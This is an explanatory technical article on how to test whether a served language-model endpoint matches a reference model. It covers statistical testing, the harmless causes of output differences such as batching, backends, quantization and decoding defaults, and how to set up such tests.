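# Testing whether a deployed language model matches a reference model

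## What it means for a served model to match a reference

Most people who use a large language model send a prompt over a network to a company that runs the model and returns the generated text. The address that accepts the prompt is an endpoint, and the interface through which programs use it is an API. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so any company with enough hardware can offer an endpoint under that model's name. Customers must rely on the provider's claim about what the endpoint runs.

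Providers have reasons to depart from the published model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a smaller model, or a copy at lower numerical precision, costs less to run, and that a provider under heavy load may send requests to whichever variant is available. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared text from 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, with text generated from the weights Meta had released for four Llama models (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024). Eleven of the endpoints produced text with a detectably different distribution. Because the test compared only text, it does not show what the providers had changed at those endpoints.

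The served model is whatever answers at the endpoint, and the reference model is a copy whose weights and settings the tester knows and trusts. Whether the two "match" depends on which of several properties the tester compares. Understanding why requires knowing how a model produces text.

### From weights and a prompt to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 3 has 128,256 of them. Given a prompt, the network combines its weights with the prompt's tokens and computes one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write it as follows, where z_i is the logit of token i and T is the temperature:

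P(i, T) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. With the same weights and prompt, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 87%, 12% and just under 2%. A token's log probability is the logarithm of its probability at temperature 1, which is about −0.41 for the first token here. Some endpoints return log probabilities along with the text.

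The software draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the model produces a stop token or the response reaches its length limit. Temperature is one of several decoding settings that affect which token is drawn. As it approaches zero, the draw approaches greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. Top-k discards all but the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Repetition and presence penalties lower the chances of tokens that the text already contains.

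For each prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and each call returns one response sampled from that distribution. Two calls with the same prompt will often return different text even when the endpoint serves the reference model, so the tester cannot look up a single correct response.

The user sees little besides the model's sampled output. The provider chooses the precision of the weights, the default decoding settings, the inference backend (the software that runs the model) and often a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's own. The user also cannot see whether the same model answers every request. At the time of their audit, Gao and colleagues found that only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimization that alters the output distribution. Such nondisclosure does not imply bad faith. *API-TAIL* (2026), which describes a test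 for substituted models, reports that one model developer's own endpoint applies a presence penalty of about 1.5.

### Same weights, same distribution, same quality

People who ask whether an endpoint serves "the same model" may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers: whether the provider runs the same weights as the reference, whether the endpoint gives every possible response the same probability as the reference does, and whether it performs tasks equally well.

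In the simplest case, an endpoint runs the exact published weights at temperature 0.5 while the reference runs at temperature 1. Their output distributions differ, as the three-token example shows, and the quality of their outputs may differ too. Cai and colleagues plotted benchmark accuracy against temperature and concluded that when a provider conceals its temperature, a low score could come from either a high temperature or a worse model.

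Quantization, which means storing or computing with numbers at lower precision, can change which questions a model gets right while barely changing its accuracy. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 25,282 benchmark items, once at its usual 16-bit precision and once as an 8-bit copy in the FP8 format. The original scored 42.43% and the copy 42.48%. Yet on 8.71% of the items, about 2,200, one version was right and the other wrong, and these differences nearly cancelled out in the average. Some of them had nothing to do with quantization, since 1.31% of the items flipped when they ran the original a second time.

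The computation can also change while the output distribution stays the same. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Kübler and colleagues class it among the methods that provably preserve the output distribution. In theory, a customer who cares only about the text has no reason to object to it, though a customer who insists that no other model touch the request would.

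If two models have the same distribution over responses for a set of prompts, they have the same expected score on those prompts, since the score depends only on the responses. But two models with the same expected score can have different distributions. A test that compares outputs gives direct evidence only on the second question, whether the distributions match, and indirect evidence on the other two.

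A detected difference does not prove that the weights have changed, because settings, system prompts and software also affect the output distribution. Even ordinary variation between machines is enough to make an exact comparison of outputs fail. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services under greedy decoding, where in theory the same weights always give the same text, and compared the results with those from their own local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The outputs never matched exactly. Chauvin and colleagues found that in one of their time series, the tokens an endpoint returned changed from one day to the next while their probabilities stayed the same. They suspect a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts between text and tokens.

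Failing to find a difference also doesn't prove that the weights are identical. With 25 prompts, 50-token responses and Llama 3's vocabulary, the number of possible prompt–response pairs has 257 digits. No sample comes near covering them all, so every test compares some summary of the text, and that summary may miss the change. Cai and colleagues trained text classifiers to distinguish the output of four models from that of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training examples per version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, about what guessing would give, even though the copies had different weights. Gao and colleagues' preferred summary counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. It detected most of the alterations they tried but was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, and they note that the distance it measures can be exactly zero for two different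 distributions.

### Testing a hypothesis about an endpoint

A tester can use statistics to quantify these uncertainties, but not to remove them. The null hypothesis, which is the assumption being tested, is that the served model matches the reference in the sense the tester has specified. Gao and colleagues write it as P = Q, where P and Q are the reference's and the endpoint's distributions over responses to a chosen set of prompts, with equal decoding settings. Because honest providers differ in their settings, a tester will usually want a composite null hypothesis, which any of several allowed configurations satisfies.

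Suppose a tester asks for one word, heads or tails, and knows from many local runs that the reference model answers "heads" half the time. She sends the same prompt to an endpoint 20 times and gets 16 heads. If the null hypothesis is true, a count at least that far from ten, in either direction, occurs in 1.2% of such experiments. This figure is the p-value. It is not the probability that the endpoint matches the reference, which also depends on how common mismatched endpoints are.

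She should choose a rule for reaching a verdict before she looks at the data. Suppose she flags the endpoint if either word comes up 15 times or more. She will then flag an endpoint that matches the reference 4.1% of the time, which is the test's false-alarm rate. Researchers commonly aim for 5%, though Kübler and colleagues remark that the number has no deeper meaning.

Now suppose the provider has switched to a model that answers "heads" 70% of the time. The rule flags it in 42% of tests. This is the test's power against that particular difference at that sample size, and it is poor, since the substitute passes more often than not. A count of 13 heads, close to the substitute's average of 14, has a p-value of 0.26 and is not flagged. With 100 calls and a threshold of 61, the false-alarm rate is 3.5% and the power rises to 98%. But against a substitute that answers "heads" 55% of the time,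 even 100 calls give a power of less than 15%.

This is why readers learn very little from being told only that an endpoint "passed". *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers of well-known models, carefully qualifies one such result, reporting no evidence of a difference "under this benchmark and sample size".

### A local reference or the endpoint's own past

For an open-weight model, the tester can download the published weights and run the reference herself. She controls its precision and settings, can draw as many samples as she can pay for, and can test directly whether the endpoint behaves like the published model. But she needs enough hardware to run the reference, and Gao and colleagues observe that most users cannot host Llama 3.1 405B. Those users have to rely on a provider they trust for the reference.

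Closed models, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, have no downloadable weights. If a third party resells access, the developer's official endpoint can stand in for the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* made this comparison and found, for example, that the output one reseller sold as GPT-5 differed from the official endpoint's on two benchmarks. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests endpoints by the tools a model picks, likewise compared nine OpenAI models through the official API and through a reseller. But the official endpoint is itself a service with undisclosed settings, and a customer who doubts the developer has no more authoritative reference to check it against.

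The remaining option is to compare the endpoint with its own past, which works for both open and closed models. The tester stores responses from one date and tests whether later responses come from the same distribution. The idea drew wide attention when *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers had fallen from 84% to 51%.

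A comparison over time tests less than a comparison with reference weights. It can detect that an endpoint has changed, but, as *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes of one such method, it does not establish what the baseline model was. An endpoint that has served the same wrong model from the first day will look stable.

### What the tester can observe

Some tests need only the text that every endpoint returns. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from single-token answers, using the fact that language models' coin flips and "random" numbers are biased in ways that vary from model to model. A tester who also holds the reference weights can learn more from the text, because she can run the reference model over a returned response and compute the probability that model gives to each token. *API-TAIL* and rank-based uniformity testing both work this way. They need log probabilities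 from the reference but not from the endpoint under test, so they can't be used for most closed models.

Log probabilities from the endpoint carry much more information per call than text does, because they show the tester part of the distribution rather than a single draw from it. However, many endpoints don't return them. Chauvin and colleagues queried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and found that 164 of the 710 they could reach (23%) returned log probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Cai and colleagues' March 2025 survey of eleven providers lists four, including Anthropic, that returned none. OpenAI then returned the top 20, but its newer models offer less access. According to a post in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, requesting log probabilities from the GPT-5 series produces an error stating that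 reasoning models do not support them.

Callers are also losing control over decoding. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documentation, the parameters a caller may set differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. OpenRouter reports that temperature, top-p and top-k settings have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. A tester cannot set the temperature of such a model to match the reference's.

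A seed is the starting number for the random draws. If the provider and the tester use the same seed and sampling procedure, the tester can replay the draws on her own copy of the model and compare the two responses token by token, instead of comparing distributions. Public APIs do not fully support this. Microsoft, for example, describes its seed parameter as a best effort at repeatable output, without a guarantee, and directs users to the system fingerprint, a separate field in the response, to monitor backend changes.

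The last two kinds of evidence require the provider's cooperation. Internal activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes before the logits, and an ordinary API does not expose them. Provider records include logs of which weights file ran on which machine, and attestations from a trusted execution environment, a sealed zone of the processor that can certify the code and weights loaded into it. An attestation is evidence on the first of the three questions, whether the weights are the same, which no amount of sampled text can settle. As Cai and colleagues point out, the customer then relies on the integrity of the hardware manufacturer instead of the provider's honesty.

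## Why the same model can give different outputs

Two copies of a model with identical weights often answer the same prompt differently, and most of the reasons are harmless. A tester who does not allow for them will flag honest providers. Many of these causes leave a recognizable trace in the text, so the tester can often identify which one is responsible.

### Rounding and the order of addition

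Computers keep a limited number of digits for each number and round after every operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1000 twice gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1008, which rounds up to 1010. BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models, has only two to three decimal digits of precision, and a single logit depends on many long sums.

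Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the operations a model needs to generate text give identical results when repeated with the same inputs on a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most language models. For example, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives results that are identical to the last bit. The post therefore disputes the common explanation that outputs vary because a GPU does many additions in parallel and combines them in whatever order they finish.

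A server processes requests together in groups called batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment, which the tester can neither see nor control. When the batch size changes, a kernel, the program for one operation on the GPU, may add numbers in a different order. With a large batch, it can give each of the GPU's cores whole sums to compute. With a small one, it may split a sum among several cores so that none is idle, and then add up the parts.

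The hardware can also change the output. Software libraries select different kernels for different GPU types, and the GPUs' matrix units round differently. Large models also run on several GPUs, which divide the sums among them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports that changing the number of GPUs can change the output even under greedy decoding.

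Mixture-of-experts models have a further source of variation. Each expert layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. If the last expert selected and the first one left out have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can swap them, and the token then passes through different weights. Such near ties are common. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found a median gap of 0.05 to 0.08 between those two scores in two models. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two engines running the same model, which had 24 expert layers. On average, the engines sent a token to different sets of experts in 3.69 layers, and only 8% of tokens went to the same experts in all 24. When the experts differed in seven or more layers, the differences between the engines'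 logits were nearly twice as widely spread as when the experts matched in every layer.

Other customers' requests can also affect the routing directly. An expert may be able to process only a limited number of tokens per batch, so which experts process a token can depend on what else is in the batch (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*).

### How a rounding error becomes a different response

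Greedy decoding removes the randomness of sampling but makes the output very sensitive to near ties. Suppose the two most probable tokens have logits of 2.00 and 1.95 and all others are negligible. Greedy decoding picks the first token. If a change in batch size raises the second logit to 2.01, it picks the second token instead. Under sampling at temperature 1, the same change lowers the first token's probability only from 0.51 to 0.50. A tester would need about 17,000 samples at that position from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, whereas one greedy output from each is enough to reveal it.

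A shift of 0.06 in the gap between the top two logits is realistic. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of NVIDIA GPU and found that the gap moved by a median of 0.063 from one GPU type to another. The typical gap was between 4 and 19, so a shift this small would not change the top token at most positions, but about 1% of positions had a gap under 0.1.

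Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and the two responses usually drift apart. Even a small disagreement rate per token makes long responses likely to differ. If two copies agree on each token with probability 0.98, independently of the others, they agree throughout a 50-token response with probability 0.98^50, or 36%. Over 500 tokens, the probability falls to 0.004%. Karvonen and colleagues measured a similar per-token rate. When they replayed a provider's random draws on a trusted copy, more than 98% of tokens matched.

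The independence assumption is only a rough guide, because disagreements cluster at near ties. Cooper and colleagues used the same kind of formula to predict how many responses would differ between GPU types, and their predictions were typically 1.5 times the measured figures. Even so, greedy text differed between at least one pair of GPU types on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. When only the makeup of the batches changed, on a single GPU type, up to 25% of pairs of runs differed.

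The clustering appears in a test by Thinking Machines Lab, which sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, under greedy decoding, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct responses, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split over Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City".

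Such differences can also affect scores. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations, compared with 2 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The length of its responses to a given problem had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens on average. On a larger mathematics benchmark, more than 90% of its responses diverged in BF16, but only 2.2% did in FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven decimal digits of precision.

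Yuan and colleagues also found variation under random sampling, but the evidence that rounding causes much of it is weaker. With 64 sampled runs per problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation across configurations of 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. If rounding were the main cause, the FP32 figure should be smaller. Most of this variation probably comes from the random sampling itself, which a tester has to deal with anyway.

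When numerical noise changes an output, the two texts start the same and then split at a token where the top two candidates were nearly tied. The tester can check for this noise by sending the same greedy request many times, since an endpoint affected by batch noise will often return different outputs. She can also use her reference copy to compare the logits of the two competing tokens at the split. Cooper and colleagues found a median gap of 0.125 between the top two logits at the first token that differed. If the endpoint's token is several logits below the reference's token, rounding is an unlikely explanation, although she should allow for a larger gap with a mixture-of-experts model.

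### Batch-invariant kernels

To fix this, Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order at every batch size. The matrix multiplication kernel uses one configuration throughout instead of the fastest one for each size. The kernel for attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens, divides those tokens into pieces of a fixed size. It always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might use four pieces of 250 at one time and a different number of pieces at another. With these kernels, all 1,000 responses to the Feynman prompt were identical.

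The new kernels were slower. Generating 1,000 short responses with an 8-billion-parameter model took 26 seconds on standard vLLM and 42 seconds on the best batch-invariant version. The two leading open-source backends, SGLang and vLLM, soon adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the SGLang version. According to *Detent* (2026), the setting that turns it on is `--enable-deterministic-inference` in SGLang and `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` in vLLM.

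Few public endpoints are likely to use these modes, because they slow down inference. *LLM-42* (2026) found in one test that adding a single request that needed repeatable output forced the whole batch onto the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. The slowdown may shrink with other methods. *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable output by controlling batch shapes instead, and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference.

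*Vosti* (2026) tested both modes and still found mismatched logits when it varied how the server divided up its work, for example by processing a prompt in smaller chunks or reusing stored results. Batch-invariant kernels also do not make results match across GPU types. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that do this for most of the computation, but on one benchmark, one token out of 381,426 still changed between GPU types because of an attention kernel they had not replaced.

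A tester can use a deterministic mode on her own machine to make the reference more repeatable, so that any remaining variation comes from the endpoint. She cannot make the endpoint repeatable this way, and an honest provider using different hardware will still fail an exact comparison.

### Inference backends

Two studies from 2026 measured how much the choice of backend matters. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, and compared each backend with Hugging Face's transformers library. They used 16-bit weights, greedy decoding, one request at a time and the same H100 GPU, and they formatted the prompts themselves. The four benchmarks covered mathematics, science, factual questions and programming.

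The largest difference, 16.6 percentage points, was on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on transformers and 61.9% on Ollama, and its answers differed between the two backends on more than 360 problems. Llama 3.1 8B varied by 10.2 points across backends. But the three Qwen3 models each varied by less than 0.4 points, so a gap of 16.6 points is far from typical.

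Pape and colleagues traced most of the large gaps to two default settings in Ollama. The first added a beginning-of-sequence token even though the prompt was already complete. Removing it raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 7.4 points. The second applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, and turning that off raised the score by 11.7 points. They tested these changes one at a time, and the two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so the effects evidently overlap. Qwen3 4B was unaffected by the first setting because its prompt format has no beginning-of-sequence token, and turning off the repetition penalty did not change its score.

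The rest came from numerical differences between the backends. Turning off individual optimizations raised or lowered scores on the 198-question science benchmark by up to 3.5 points, a net change of seven answers. In one backend, exact ties between tokens went to whichever parallel thread finished first.

Most backends gave the same score in all 12 repeated runs of that benchmark, but the score differed between backends. A tester who repeats her reference run on only one backend will therefore underestimate how much honest endpoints can vary. The differences between backends remained when Pape and colleagues switched to another GPU type and when they sampled at temperature 0.7.

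Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, used smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but varied more factors at once. They ran three models in five frameworks on six benchmarks, with four sets of decoding settings, and collected about 7.2 million responses per model. The frameworks were transformers, its "pipeline" wrapper, LangChain (which adds a layer on top of that wrapper), vLLM and Ollama. Ollama used a converted copy of the weights, so only the other four used exactly the same weights.

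The effect depended heavily on the model. Under greedy decoding, Gemma 3 1B's scores moved by an average of 1 point or less on every framework. Llama 3.2 1B's scores moved by 5.5 points on Ollama but barely moved on vLLM. They moved by 4.9 points on LangChain, even though LangChain ran the same in-memory copy of the model as the baseline. Masoudian and colleagues attribute that difference to how LangChain handles prompts.

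They also estimated how much each cause contributes to the variation a user would see with every framework at its default settings. Backend differences alone, under greedy decoding, accounted for about 39% of that variance, and sampling and differing default settings accounted for the rest. They acknowledge that this division is rough because the causes interact. It suggests that matching the decoding settings removes much of the variation but leaves a substantial part.

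Switching backends can have effects ranging from outputs that diverge only late in the text to a large drop in accuracy, so the text alone seldom shows that the backend is the cause. The best check is to run the reference on several backends and see whether one of them behaves like the endpoint. Published benchmark scores are a poor substitute because papers often don't name the backend they used. Among 2,257 papers that ran open-weight models locally and released no code, Pape and colleagues found that only 36% did.

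### Quantization

Quantization replaces each number with the nearest value on a coarser scale. Four bits can represent 16 values. If a group of weights lies between −0.8 and 0.7, the software can space the 16 values 0.1 apart and store a weight of 0.234 as 0.2. Eight bits allow 256 values and much smaller errors. Each logit depends on very many rounded weights, and their errors partly cancel.

Providers can also quantize the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the server doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. In long conversations this cache takes up a lot of memory, and storing its values in 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. The weights stay the same, so a provider can truthfully say that it runs the published weights even though its outputs differ from those of a deployment with a 16-bit cache.

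Unlike batch noise, weight rounding is the same on every request. It shifts the output distribution in a fixed way, so taking more samples makes the shift easier to detect. The size of the shift depends on the number of bits and the rounding method. An average score that matches the original model's, like that of Kübler and colleagues' 8-bit Llama, does not rule out a shift.

Compressing a mixture-of-experts model can also change which experts its router selects, even when the router remains in 16 bits. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* found that compression to 4 bits changed the set of selected experts in 40% to 57% of cases, counting each layer at each token separately. Forcing the compressed models to use the original routing eliminated 7% to 15% of the changed tokens at 4 bits and 48% to 66% at 8 bits. Changes in expert selection can therefore cause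 much of the difference between an 8-bit copy and its original.

A single greedy response from a quantized copy may look just like the result of numerical noise, matching the reference's response until two tokens are almost equally likely and then diverging. The tester can run quantized copies of her reference and compare the endpoint with each, preferably over many prompts. She should also ask the provider what precision it uses for the weights and the key-value cache.

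Whether quantization is benign depends on what the provider promised. Karvonen and colleagues assume an agreed specification that names the weights, the precision and the sampling settings. Their null hypothesis is that the provider's output differs from the reference only by acceptable numerical noise. They count 4-bit weights and an 8-bit cache as violations when the specification is 16-bit, and they also count a wrong temperature as a violation. If the provider labels an endpoint as 8-bit, or the customer agreed to 8-bit service in advance, 8-bit rounding is part of what the customer bought. If the provider advertises the original model and doesn't disclose the quantization, the change is not honest, even if its effect on quality is small.

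### Decoding settings

If the model's probabilities at temperature 1 are p_i, the softmax formula implies that at temperature T the software draws each token with a probability proportional to p_i^(1/T). For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1, then at temperature 0.7 the exponent is 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and the three powers are about 0.482, 0.179 and 0.037. Dividing each by their sum, 0.698, gives probabilities of about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05.

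Changing the temperature from 1 to T multiplies the logarithm of the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities by the same factor, 1/T. For example, a token that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 is 2.7 times as likely at 0.7. A tester can estimate this factor from prompts with short answers. If one value of T fits all the prompts, temperature is a good explanation for the difference in outputs.

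Truncation removes tokens altogether. A top-k of 2, or a top-p of 0.85, would delete the third token from the original example and leave the others at 0.67 and 0.33. The deleted token then never appears in the output. If a token has a probability of 0.10 on the reference, the chance that it never appears in 100 independent draws is about 1 in 38,000.

In the usual implementation, a repetition penalty of 1.1 divides the positive logits of tokens that have already appeared by 1.1. A logit of 20 falls to 18.2, which cuts the token's odds by a factor of about six. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount instead, and the value of 1.5 that *API-TAIL* inferred for one developer's endpoint would cut the odds by a factor of 4.5. Both penalties make the model avoid words it would normally reuse, which is especially harmful in mathematics, where a solution must repeat the same numbers and symbols.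 Asking the model to write one word 50 times is a quick way to check for such a penalty.

Callers who leave a setting blank get the backend's default, and defaults differ widely. Masoudian and colleagues recorded these for Llama 3.2 1B, in the software versions they tested:

| Framework | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k | Repetition penalty | Maximum new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | 1.0 | 20 |
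| vLLM | 1.0 | 1.00 | off | 1.0 | 16 |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 1.1 | no limit |

A token with a probability of 0.60 at temperature 1 would appear 73% of the time at the first row's temperature, 60% at the second's and 65% at the third's, even before truncation. The length limits alone would make many responses impossible to compare. Setting every parameter explicitly guards against these differences.

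Some endpoints accept a parameter but ignore or replace it, as those for some recent reasoning models do with temperature. To check, the tester can send the same prompt 50 times at temperature 0 and 50 times at temperature 1. If the responses vary equally in both groups, the setting probably has no effect, and she should run the reference at whatever temperature best fits the endpoint's output.

### Text around the prompt, filters and caches

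The model receives more text than the user types. A chat template turns a conversation into one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. If the provider uses an outdated template or adds a marker twice, the model receives a different prompt, and the output distribution can differ from the first token on. With numerical noise, the responses typically start out the same.

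Even a correct template can change a model's output. The Llama 3.2 template normally inserts a date into the system prompt. Cooper and colleagues noticed that when a set of runs continued past midnight, the later runs received a different prompt. Up to 37.6% of responses then differed between GPU types where they would otherwise have agreed. They fixed the date in all their reported experiments. A tester comparing responses from different days should do the same on her reference and, if the endpoint allows it, in the request.

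Tokenizers can also differ, through a changed vocabulary file or different handling of spaces. Two different token sequences can decode to the same text, so comparing tokens may show a change that comparing characters does not. A default system prompt has a broader effect and may change the tone, length and formatting of answers, and how often the model refuses. Many endpoints report how many prompt tokens they processed. If the tester's own template and tokenizer produce 31 tokens and the endpoint reports 58, text has probably been added. A system prompt supplied by the tester may replace the provider's, though some providers add theirs regardless.

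Reasoning models often have a setting, commonly called reasoning effort, that controls how much intermediate work they do before answering. A provider may lower the default to save money, which makes responses shorter and faster but may reduce accuracy on hard problems. Responses can also be shorter for other reasons. In Pape and colleagues' tests, the DeepSeek model's responses to science questions were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter on Ollama than on transformers, with no such setting involved. The tester should request a specific effort level and compare the reported number of reasoning tokens with the reference model's.

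Safety filters are usually separate programs that inspect the prompt or the response. They may block a request, cut off an answer or substitute a standard refusal. These stock refusals and abrupt stops appear only on certain subjects, so harmless control prompts will usually be unaffected. A change in the refusal rate is weaker evidence of a filter, because the backend may also affect how the model responds to harmful requests. Pape and colleagues found that the success rate of adversarial prompts against the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points between backends.

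With prefix caching, the server stores its intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when another request begins the same way. This can change the order in which numbers are added. In Thinking Machines Lab's example, an attention kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens. If 80 tokens are cached and 48 are new, a kernel that handles the two groups separately needs five blocks, three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Processing all 128 tokens together takes four. The difference produces the usual numerical noise, which can make the output of the first request with a given prompt differ from later ones.

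With response caching, the server returns a stored answer without running the model. Long responses that repeat word for word at temperature 1 are a clear sign of caching. A tester who makes 100 calls and receives ten stored answers ten times each has only ten samples. If she treats them as 100 independent draws, her false-alarm rate may be far higher than she intended. She can usually avoid cached answers by adding a short random string to each prompt, but the comparison is only fair if she adds the same strings to the reference's prompts.

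### Updates and routing

A moving model name on an API, such as one ending in "latest", refers to whichever checkpoint (saved set of weights) the developer currently recommends. When the developer releases a new checkpoint, the weights behind the name change openly, often without any action by the customer. The new checkpoint can differ in almost any way, including factual knowledge, style and accuracy. A test against last month's responses will then correctly find a difference, even though nobody has broken a promise.

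A dated version is supposed to refer to one checkpoint for as long as the developer offers it, so a legitimate weight update should not explain a change in its outputs. But the date normally doesn't specify the serving software. The provider may install a new backend version, move to other GPUs, correct the chat template or change a default. These changes can all alter the outputs, and can also introduce faults. Karvonen and colleagues cite a bug in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and kept the most likely tokens out of the output.

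The tester's own software can cause the same problem. If she upgrades vLLM between two runs of the reference, the new version may produce different text from the same weights. She should record the exact versions and keep a copy of the old environment so that she can run the reference under both. The provider's release notes may mention an update, and if the endpoint returns a system fingerprint, a change in it indicates one. An unchanged fingerprint is weaker evidence that nothing was updated, because the provider decides which changes alter it.

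A router, which forwards requests to several providers, can make all of these differences appear within one day. One request may reach a 16-bit copy on vLLM and the next an 8-bit copy on another backend. Pape and colleagues note that routers may also translate parameters, retry failed requests and fall back to another provider or model. They recommend recording the routing policy and the provider and model that answered each request. If the router allows it, the tester should select one provider and turn off fallbacks.

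| Cause | Trace in the outputs | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, GPU type, number of GPUs, expert routing | Greedy responses share an opening, then split at a near tie | Repeat one greedy request; measure the gap between the two tokens on the reference |
| Inference backend | Anything from late splits to a large drop in score; each backend may repeat its own results exactly | Run the reference on several backends with identical prompt tokens |
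| Quantized weights or key-value cache | A small shift that persists over many samples | Compare with quantized copies of the reference; ask about the precision of both |
| Temperature | One value of T explains the change in all token frequencies | Compare short answers with the reference at several temperatures |
| Top-k or top-p | Less probable tokens never appear | Count a token of known probability over 100 or more draws |
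| Repetition or presence penalty | Unusual avoidance of words already used | Request one word many times |
| Ignored parameter | Output does not respond to the setting | Compare responses at extreme values |
| Chat template or tokenizer | Differences from the first token on, or the same text in different tokens | Compare prompt-token counts; fix the date |
| Default system prompt | Consistent change in tone, format or refusals | Compare prompt-token counts; supply a system prompt |
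| Reasoning effort | Longer or shorter reasoning and different response times | Set the effort explicitly; compare reasoning-token counts |
| Safety filter | Stock refusals or abrupt stops on certain subjects | Add harmless control prompts |
| Prefix cache | Numerical noise; the first request may differ from later ones | Compare first and repeated requests |
| Response cache | Long word-for-word repeats at nonzero temperature | Add a random string to each prompt |
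| New checkpoint behind a moving name | Sudden change, often including knowledge and style | Request the dated version |
| Change of serving software | Sudden change under the same dated name | Read release notes and system fingerprints; run the reference on old and new versions |
| Routing among providers | Responses to one prompt fall into distinct groups | Record the provider for each request; select one and turn fallbacks off |

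## Setting up the test: reference, allowed configurations, prompts and controls

Because many harmless causes can change the outputs, the tester should write down the reference, the allowed configurations, the prompts, the sample size and the flagging rule before scoring any responses. TokenRhythm Technologies, which developed *API-TAIL*, did this and set its thresholds on different prompts from those it used in the audits.

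### Fixing the reference

The tester should record the exact checkpoint and a hash of every file she downloads, because developers sometimes revise files without changing the model's name. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one byte changes the code. If two testers' hashes of the weight files match, they have the same weights. The tokenizer and chat template need hashes too, since a developer can correct a template without changing the weights.

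She also has to choose a precision, a backend and a GPU type. It is usually best to start with the precision in which the developer released the weights, since customers will take the model's name to mean that version. She can use one hardware and software setup or mix several. Gao and colleagues generated their reference text on four types of GPU with two software libraries, so their reference includes some ordinary variation. A single setup is easier to reproduce, and she can cover the variation by listing other setups as allowed configurations.

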